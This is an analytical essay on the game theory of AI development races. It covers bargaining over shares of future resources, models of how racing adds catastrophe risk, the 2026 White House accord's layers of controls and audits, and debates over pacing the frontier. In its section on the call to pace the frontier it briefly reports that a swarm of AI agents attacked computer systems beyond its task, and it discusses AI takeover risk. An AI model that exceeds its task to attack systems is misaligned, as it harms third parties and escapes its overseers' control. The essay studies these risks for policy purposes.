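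Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their model by making a firm's internal progress visible only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Hidden progress can therefore undermine restraint even between firms that start with accurate beliefs about each other.

Values are harder to observe than technology, and a linear valuer may have particular trouble proving hers. Suppose two rivals face an even race with a 20% risk, and A, who is linear, can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A thinks it equally likely that B is also linear and needs 40%, or that B has quickly diminishing returns and would accept 10%. Offering 40% satisfies either kind of rival and leaves A with 60%. Offering 10% leaves A with 90% if B accepts and a race worth 40% if B refuses, for an average of 65%. A therefore makes the low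 offer, and half the time B is linear and a race follows, even though both would have accepted a 60–40 split.

B could announce that it is linear, but a B that would settle for 10% has reason to say the same. Fearon proves a general version of this for statements that a side can make without giving anything up. If A demanded less after one statement than after another, B would make the one that lowered A's demand, whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings had little effect on German beliefs.

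A signal of resolve is convincing only if a less determined side would not want to send it. Mobilising an army meets this condition because it creates a real danger of war. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a sudden, expensive investment in computing power, which would show resolve but also speed up the race.

Better information should help, although the evidence comes from models with narrow assumptions. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models two initially identical parties that escalate until one concedes or disaster strikes, each unsure how much it would gain by prevailing. If their gains are independent, giving both parties more accurate information about their own gains raises the chance that one concedes in time. This result does not cover information about a rival's capabilities. To provide that, Kreps proposes tracking computing power and auditing hardware,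 but concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. Delaney also favours transparency, but cautions that a country might become more alarmed by what it learned. A country will also demand less in a settlement if it discovers it is further behind than it thought, and more if it discovers it is ahead.

Even with accurate estimates, rivals who can see the whole range may be unable to trust each other to honour a split within it.

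### Dividing in proportion to power

The two sides could still disagree about where to settle within a 20-point range. Tomasik proposes dividing the future roughly according to each side's probability of winning, which depends on its money, technology, political support and potential for growth. This conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. Tomasik accepts that "might makes right" in such bargains, because a side that could expect more from fighting won't sign for less. Each side can decide separately, by its own values, how much it *should* care about other people's interests.

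For linear rivals who agree about the odds, this power-weighted split always lies inside the range. In the example with p = 0.6 and r = 0.2, it gives A 60% and B 40%, so each gets 25% more than the race was worth to it. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which Tomasik also discusses, is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over racing. In the example, each side gains 10 percentage points, so A gets 58% and B gets 42%.

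The two rules differ more when one side is much stronger and the race is very dangerous. If A has a 90% chance of winning and the race risk is 50%, A gets 90% under the power-weighted rule but only 70% under Nash's. B does better under Nash's rule because, if talks broke down, A would lose 45 points of expected value relative to the power-weighted split and B would lose only 5. The danger of the race therefore gives the weaker side leverage, as long as it can credibly refuse to sign.

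Rivals may also have reason to trade because they need different resources. Tomasik imagines that paperclip makers need planets for their iron and carbon, while a faction that wants to run simulations of happy minds needs stars for energy, so each can give up what it needs less. If such swaps made every share worth 10% more to its owner, the optimism condition would become a + b < 1.1/(1 − r). At a 10% race risk, two sides that were each 60% confident would then have a split they both preferred to racing, which they would not have without the swaps.

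Tomasik offers several tentative reasons why compromise isn't more common if it is so attractive. Animals may find it harder to estimate who would win than to fight and find out, and each has an incentive to deceive the other about its strength. Some compromises also go unnoticed, as when one animal displays its size and another backs down without a fight.

As a human example, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control or abortion debates could cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause that both support. This doesn't seem to have become common practice. Each side may think its own dollars are more effective, which is the optimism problem again, or the less effective side may insist on a one-to-one exchange because any other ratio would mean admitting it is less effective. Some spending has no exact opposite, such as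 what Planned Parenthood spends on medical services rather than lobbying. Donors may also give mainly to show which side they are on.

Sacred values are another obstacle. Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a deal in which the other side concedes something it holds sacred. The formula for the bargaining range assumes that a party will trade anything for enough in return, which is more plausible for a linear valuer than for the governments and movements she has to deal with.

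### More than two parties

Adding parties does not by itself reduce the surplus. If only one can win, the parties' true chances still sum to 1, so their thresholds still sum to 1 − r. Three parties with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% in a race with a 20% risk need shares of 40%, 24% and 16%, which again leaves 20 points.

However, the effect of overoptimism can grow with the number of parties. If two evenly matched parties each overrate their chances by 5 percentage points, their estimates sum to 110%, so a race risk just over 9% is enough for a deal. If five evenly matched parties make the same error, each puts its chances at 25% instead of 20%. Their estimates sum to 125%, so the risk has to exceed 20% for a deal.

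A party whose signature is essential can also hold out for more. In the three-way example, the weakest party needs only 16%, but the other two would rather give it up to 36% than race. Each of the three can use the same reasoning to demand the extra 20 points, but they cannot all get them. The Forethought article describes the same difficulty in collective deals between individuals, where any one person can threaten to walk away and coordination gets harder as more people are involved.

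Tomasik also notes that a split may satisfy every party separately and still collapse because some of them would do better by leaving together. Suppose three equal parties face a race with a 10% risk, and any two of them could pool their efforts for an 80% chance of beating the third. Alone, each party would settle for 30%, so each would accept an equal three-way split. But any pair can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% by breaking away, and an equal split gives a pair only 67%. No other split would satisfy every pair either. The three pairs would need 216% in total, but their shares always sum to 200% because each party belongs to two pairs. The race risk would have to be at least one in six before any split could satisfy every pair.

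## How much catastrophe risk racing adds

The threshold p(1 − r)/(1 − c) falls below a party's chance of winning only if racing is more dangerous than settling. Nobody can measure the race risk r or the settlement risk c in advance, but several models explain why competitors would take risks they would all rather avoid, and a few give illustrative figures for the extra danger.

### Private gains and shared danger

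Suppose three evenly matched laboratories are in a race that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Each has a one-third chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.30 to each. One laboratory then moves half its safety staff to work on making its models more capable. Its chance of winning rises to 40%, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 15%. Racing is now worth more to that laboratory, at 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, but less to each rival, at 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. The rivals have the same reason to move their own safety staff. Once all three have done so, each again has a one-third chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, but the risk has reached 25%, so racing is worth only 0.25 to each.

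The laboratory that moved first got all of the improvement in its odds, but much of the added danger fell on its rivals, whose prospects it had no reason to consider. Economists call this kind of harm to others an *externality*. A settlement removes the reward for getting ahead, and if it also limits speed, it can make the parties take account of the danger they create for each other.

Haste can lead to catastrophe in several ways. *Against racing to AGI* lists takeover by AI systems whose goals their developers did not intend, catastrophic misuse of systems that do what their users want, and a war started to stop a rival from building AGI first. It also lists harms that accumulate and a gradual takeover by aligned AI. Racing puts speed ahead of precautions against all of these risks, and solving alignment would still leave all but the first.

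Small increases in separate dangers add up. If a settled world faced five independent dangers of 2% each, its total risk would be 9.6%. If racing raised each danger to 5%, the total would be 22.6%, and the acceptance threshold would fall to 0.86p.

### Skill, enmity and information

Much later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

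The teams' goals also differ from those of a single careful developer. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, an assumption also built into the simple formula p(1 − r).

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In equilibrium all of them choose the same safety level, q, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth qe, because the AI succeeds with probability q and the team then gains e from owning it. The benefit of skimping is therefore εqe/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team's own carelessness does harm only if it would have won anyway. The two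 are equal when q = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

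| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column. Rivals who see no value in each other's success therefore run the most dangerous race, but they also have the widest range of splits to choose from if they can avoid racing.

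The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. If two fully hostile teams compete in a field where skill matters more (μ = 2), the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up the difference. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 makes the project safe. Supporters of racing rely on similar reasoning when they argue for a large lead.

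In this model, better information makes the race more dangerous if the rivals fail to agree, which complicates the case for transparency as an aid to bargaining. The effect varies, though, and at an enmity of 0.5 public knowledge is the safer kind in the table. Adding teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At the same enmity and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats four others.

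Nobody has measured μ, so the percentages show the direction of each effect but little about its size in a real race. The model also assumes that a team taking full precautions is perfectly safe. This favors settling, because any settlement that enforced those precautions would have a c of zero.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

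In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. The economists' explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, is that a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the equivalent conditions in its model the "suicide region".

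A developer's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it considers racing safe. Suppose one of three evenly matched laboratories believes that the race carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that dropping out would lower this only to 45%. If the laboratory values resources linearly and cares only about those it controls, staying in is worth 0.333 × 0.5, or about 17% of future resources, and dropping out is worth nothing. It should race, but also accept any safe settlement that offers it more than 17%. The same reasoning explains why the head of an AI company might warn of extinction, ask for regulation and keep building. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about industry-wide rules, which a firm may support because they relieve the pressure to cut corners.

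The model also implies that restricting chips or money may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical number of firms and lowers it on the other. When there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on capability. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help by encouraging private developers to be more careful.

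All of this assumes that racers weigh the danger correctly, and the experimental evidence on that is thin. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two people repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced up to a 60% chance of losing everything in one version and a 90% chance in another. Theory predicted more restraint at 90%, but the preregistered comparison found no clear difference. Exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, among other things. The setback in this game affects only the winner, so the experiment tests how people respond to a private danger rather than a shared one.

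### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Li Gan quantifies the mechanism in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models a *takeoff period* that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. When they race, they put 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research.

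Installed computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Better models also speed up research, so the same computing power produces ten times as much progress at the end of the takeoff as at the start. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three months. About three-quarters of the danger falls in that second half.

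The danger comes partly from using a powerful system, which adds risk every month, and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the racing rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower takeoff gives people more safety knowledge when they reach each new level of capability, but it also exposes them to the risks of each level for longer. With Gan's main assumptions, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, though slowing down would only prolong the danger if safety research produced no knowledge.

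The laboratories compete for a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's final value. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything for all of them.

Gan then asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. Under a common rule that slows all three together, a month's delay costs only the wait, which Gan puts at 0.25% of final value (3% a year). A racing laboratory also loses about 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. And a laboratory that slows alone makes only its own systems safer, which removes a third of the danger that all three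 would remove by slowing together. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's slowing by everyone would remove at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In symbols, this hurdle is

Nδ + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, δ is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the reward for a head start (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The racing laboratories' hurdle is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

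| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, speed has no effect on the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
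| Three laboratories, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A settlement that fixes shares but lets each laboratory choose its pace most closely resembles the case in which speed has no effect on the prize. Gan describes that case as a lottery that each laboratory has a one-third chance of winning, and a risk-neutral laboratory would value that chance the same as a guaranteed third of the prize. Fixing the shares would then lower the risk from 75% to 12%, and adding a common speed limit would lower it to 6%. Without the contest, longtermists who do not discount the future at all would slow down even more than Gan's laboratories, because they would accept any delay that reduced the danger.

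The exercise shows that impatience and shared danger alone could not justify racing this fast, since together they account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points in the hurdle. In the model, the contest accounts for the rest. These results do not show that real laboratories race this fast because of the prize, since Gan assumes the 50% research share and then chooses κ so that racing laboratories will pick it.

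The contest's share of the danger depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If the laboratories first took full account of the danger their own research creates, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to every reward for speed.

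A less dangerous technology makes the contest less important. If full-speed racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for an average of 44% of that gap. The length of the takeoff matters less. If it lasts 36 months at full speed and the full-speed risk is still 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. Three restrictions probably matter more than these variations: danger ends when the takeoff does, only loss of control over AI counts as catastrophe, and there are no foreign competitors.

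### When one laboratory slows down

According to UChicago Harris's account of the fragmentation model, if one company can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Gan finds a much weaker effect. If one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. If one laboratory cuts to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

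Near an even race, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with a laboratory's other value, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two, so rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint.

By Gan's formulas, a laboratory that slows down to achieve this partial reduction in risk would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. If the prize were control of the future, p(1 − r) would drop from 8.3% to about 0.5%. A linear valuer running a laboratory should therefore be reluctant to slow down alone, even if she would accept a settlement on very modest terms.

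In the ideal case, publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If all the laboratories released every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance a single frontier they all depended on. Gan shows that they would then choose the coordinated pace without any limit on research. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, which gives the publisher a head start again, and they also reach foreign rivals.

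### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. The term "super intelligence" in the agreement's name reflects an executive order of the same day that told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

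The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
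- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

The companies say they are "committed to doing this" and agree to "meet regularly to establish standards". They leave legislation for later, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

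Gan concludes that the accord would not change the speed of the modelled race. Each laboratory could still choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and would still gain as much by speeding up. Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory without changing that incentive. A voluntary promise to slow down would not hold either, because every laboratory would gain by breaking it. A binding limit on the share of computing power put into capability research could work, but it would raise questions under competition law because rivals would be agreeing to restrict their activities.

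The audits may still make the race safer. If they led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 53.6%. One reason it would not fall further is that the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. We cannot tell from the model how well auditors or board committees would do their jobs, and the accord does not require companies to publish what the auditors find.

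A safer race also weakens a linear valuer's reason to settle. With the higher safety share, a common rule would lower the risk to 4.1%, so her threshold would be 0.464/0.959 of p, or 0.48p. With the lower share, it would be 0.25/0.942 of p, or 0.27p. She should welcome the audits because they make her better off if there is no settlement, but once the audits work, she should ask for more in a settlement.

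### From scenarios to thresholds

The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. The project favors a *safety-case regime*, in which independent assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate the existential risk of its planned work, and the government would cap that risk. In a worked example, the assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The regime in this example would reduce the chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

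Gan adopts both figures as targets and adds a lower-risk scenario that starts at 25%. In that scenario, the safety-case regime cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion, which lowers the risk to 10%. Entering each pair of risks into the formula gives a threshold, but nobody has measured any of these risks.

| Comparison | Race risk (r) | Settlement risk (c) | Smallest share worth taking | At even odds |
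|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, safety-case regime | 75% | 40% | 0.42p | 21% |
| Gan, common rule | 75% | 5.8% | 0.27p | 13% |
| Gan, common rule, more safety research | 53.6% | 4.1% | 0.48p | 24% |
| Gan, lower case, safety-case regime | 25% | 10% | 0.83p | 42% |
| Gan, lower case, common rule | 25% | 3.8% | 0.78p | 39% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 75% with racing and 40% with a settlement, even a party certain to win the race should accept half of everything, because it should settle for any share above 42%. If the risks are 25% and 10%, a party should accept half only if its chance of winning is below 60%. A party that is sure of its values and its odds of winning may therefore still be unsure whether to settle, because it does not know which pair of risks is closer to the truth.

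The rows are not independent evidence for a low threshold, because all those that start from 75% come from the same worked example. Gan notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. His estimate offers some support, but it is another person's judgement and describes an especially careless race.

These policies are also only loosely comparable to settlements. The safety-case regime would bind American companies while the United States continued to compete with China, and it would not divide future resources. An agreement between the two countries might do better. The AI Futures Project estimates that American restraint alone could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But if such an agreement collapsed, the chips left unused under it could lead to a very fast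 takeoff, so c depends heavily on whether restraint lasts.

The correct r is the risk without a settlement, which need not mean full-speed racing. If Washington would impose a safety-case regime anyway, r is 40% in the AI Futures Project's example. A settlement with China that lowered the risk to 20% would then give a threshold of (0.6/0.8)p, or 0.75p. Using the 75% risk from full-speed racing instead would give (0.25/0.8)p, or about 0.31p, and would lead a linear valuer to accept less than half as much as she should.

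### What experts estimate

AI researchers tend to give much lower probabilities of catastrophe than these scenarios assume. Gan cites medians of 5% to 10% from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The survey appeared in a journal in 2025 but had circulated since January 2024, so it predates nearly three years of rapid progress. Gan bases the lower scenario on a 2022 estimate from the group Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

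Estimates like these cover the total risk from AI, averaged over every way its development might go. A linear valuer needs separate estimates of the risk if the parties race and the risk if they settle. Gan argues that an estimate for full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall one, because the overall estimate includes futures in which AI develops more slowly or more carefully.

An estimate of the total risk of catastrophe puts some limit on how much risk racing adds. Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 10% and the chance of a race at 80%. If she believes a settlement would be perfectly safe, all the risk must come from racing, so r is 12.5% and the threshold is 0.875p. If she believes racing and settling are equally dangerous, r and c are both 10% and the threshold is p. If p is 50%, the smallest share of future resources worth accepting could therefore be anywhere from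 44% to 50%, or more than 50% if she thinks settling is more dangerous than racing.

The same calculation with Samotsvety's 25% gives a range from 34% to 50%. A higher total risk can justify a larger concession, but doesn't always. A survey would have to ask experts for both probabilities to find out how much they think a settlement is worth.

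## Arguments that racing is the safer course

Some people think settling is more dangerous than racing. Their most common reason is that they trust one competitor more than the others and want it to finish first.

### The careful leader

Heads of AI companies have publicly argued that the world is safer if their own company leads. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has described American-led, democratic AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian versions. Anthropic's chief executive makes the same argument about countries, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026).

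Suppose a linear valuer's side has an even chance of finishing first. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if her side builds the AI and 30% if the rival does. If she places no value on a rival's win, the rival's higher risk doesn't change her expected value from racing, because she gets nothing when the rival finishes first, with or without a catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 to her, and she should refuse any safe settlement that offers less than 49%. If she used the average risk of 16% instead, she would get 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42 and might accept a settlement up to seven percentage points too low.

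The formula p(1 − r) still works if p remains the chance of winning *given that no catastrophe happens*. Out of 100 races, 84 end safely and her side wins 49 of those, so p is 58%. Multiplying that by 0.84 gives 0.49 again. The mistake is to use the chance of finishing first as p while using the average risk as r.

Given her confidence, she should accept an equal split only if the settlement carries a risk below 2%. If the risk is 5%, she should insist on a share of almost 52%.

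The two sides can still make a deal if the rival admits to being careless. The rival's threshold is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, which leaves 16 points to divide. But each side may believe that it is the careful one. Both then demand 49%, which leaves only two points, so no split would be acceptable if the settlement carried a risk above 2%. If each side would in fact run a 30% risk, a deal could save 30% of the future, but their mistaken beliefs would leave only two of those 30 points to bargain over, and they could lose all 30 by racing. This can happen even if they agree about who is ahead.

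*Strategic Preemption* calls this problem the "Saviour's Trap". In its model, a developer compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy. V is the value of a working system, I is the cost of deploying it, D is the damage from a catastrophe, and π is the chance that a deployment is safe. If the winner takes everything, going first is better by

π(self) × V − I + D × [π(self) − π(rival)].

The last term is the *saviour premium*, the benefit a developer sees in keeping the technology out of less careful hands. Suppose deployment costs 10, and the developer estimates its own chance of success at 98% and its rival's at 70%. If D is zero, it deploys once the system is worth 10.2. If D is 20, it deploys at 4.5. Once D passes about 36, it would deploy even a worthless system to get there before its rival, so the developers who fear catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to hurry.

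The saviour premium affects people who would much rather see a rival succeed safely than see everyone fail, but not a linear valuer who considers defeat as bad as extinction, because her D is zero.

Sharing the prize doesn't always remove the incentive to deploy first. In the model, equally careful rivals who split the prize equally have no reason to do so. But a side that trusts only its own engineers would still expect going first to raise the chance of there being a prize from 70% to 98%. Even with a D of zero, that side would accept the cost of 10 once V exceeded about 71. Rivals who distrust each other's engineering therefore need to agree on safety standards or joint development, as well as on how to split the prize.

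### How far to trust a leader's confidence

Competition may favor the overconfident. In an early paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong expected that the powers most optimistic or most cavalier about the risk would be more likely to take the lead. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the argument for racing looks the same whoever makes it. He compares a jingoistic post by an American entrepreneur with "plan C", a fallback that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under plan C, the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use the lead to make it safe. Buterin finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful, but thinks both amount to the good side accelerating before the bad side catches up.

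Some developers may really be safer than others. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic's models show fewer everyday signs of misalignment than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But CA23 doubts that Anthropic can race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause for alignment research, because its lead may be less than a month. In Gan's model, a month of safety research at the racing rate would cut later danger by only about 8%. A laboratory that switched all its computing power to safety would learn faster, but how much faster depends on how well alignment research can use a sudden increase in computing power, which nobody has tried on that scale.

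A winner might also gain time by force. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a power with a decisive early advantage could impose safety rules on everyone and "go slow" on later steps. This is probably the strongest argument for racing, since it requires only a short lead. But the early systems would have to be strong enough to overpower every rival and safe enough not to cause a catastrophe themselves, even though their developers had built them in a hurry.

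Amodei says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" is an attempt to spread responsible practices through competition, and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and that a company in second place could still set an example.

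Haste can reduce or eliminate the careful leader's advantage. If the valuer's side raised its chance of finishing first from 50% to 55% but its own risk rose from 2% to 12%, the value of racing would fall slightly, from 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49 to 0.55 × 0.88 = 0.484.

### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

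He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to do this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

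Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. So a developer that trusts its own caution is saying that racing is more dangerous than a coordinated slowdown. That is stronger evidence for r > c than the same opinion from a critic, although Anthropic might also benefit commercially from rules that bind its competitors.

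Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A settlement that held for only a year or two could greatly reduce c if Amodei is right. If Lifland is, the settlement would have to last much longer, and no plausible lead would give a careful winner enough time.

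### Dangers that grow with delay

Waiting longer is not always safer, because the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers also add up over time. Gan's model compares the risk *per step* of training stronger systems with the risk *per year* of using existing ones, but it leaves out these other dangers.

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of delay removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that other existential dangers continue until superintelligence arrives, and that a successful system then ends them.

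| Delay | Risk from building the AI | Total risk if other dangers are 0.2% a year | Total risk if other dangers are 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 years | 6.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| 5 years | 3.3% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| 10 years | 1.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| 20 years | 0.1% | 4.0% | 18.3% |

If the other dangers total 1% a year, a settlement with a ten-year delay is more dangerous than racing. An evenly matched linear valuer should then demand slightly more than half. She should still prefer a five-year delay to none. In this example, building immediately is the safest choice only if the other dangers exceed about 2.5% a year.

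For a longtermist, most disasters don't count towards that figure. Shulman and Armstrong note that even a nuclear war or pandemic that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could eventually rebuild civilisation. The annual risk of permanent ruin should therefore be well below the annual risk of a terrible disaster.

Existing AI systems can remain dangerous during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh use the term *state risk*, which they credit to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, for danger that persists as long as the most capable system stays ahead of safety. Suppose the leading firm is one year of full-speed work ahead of safety, safety advances at half the firm's top speed, and any gap creates a 5% annual hazard of disaster. A pause would close the gap in two years, with a 9.5% risk of disaster in the meantime, and the danger would then end. Two years of racing would carry the same risk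 but double the gap.

Safety might not keep advancing at that rate if capabilities are frozen, though, because progress may require experience with more capable models. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a benefit in advancing capabilities when the safety case is strong, because this gives researchers more time to use capable AI for safety work. A settlement could allow this by limiting the pace of development without stopping it.

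A pause might also become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026, a pseudonym) argues that rapid progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. A permanent halt could count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential. A settlement with a 5% chance of causing a permanent halt therefore has a c of at least 5%. With a 10% race risk, a c of 5% would raise an evenly matched party's threshold from 45% to 47.4%.

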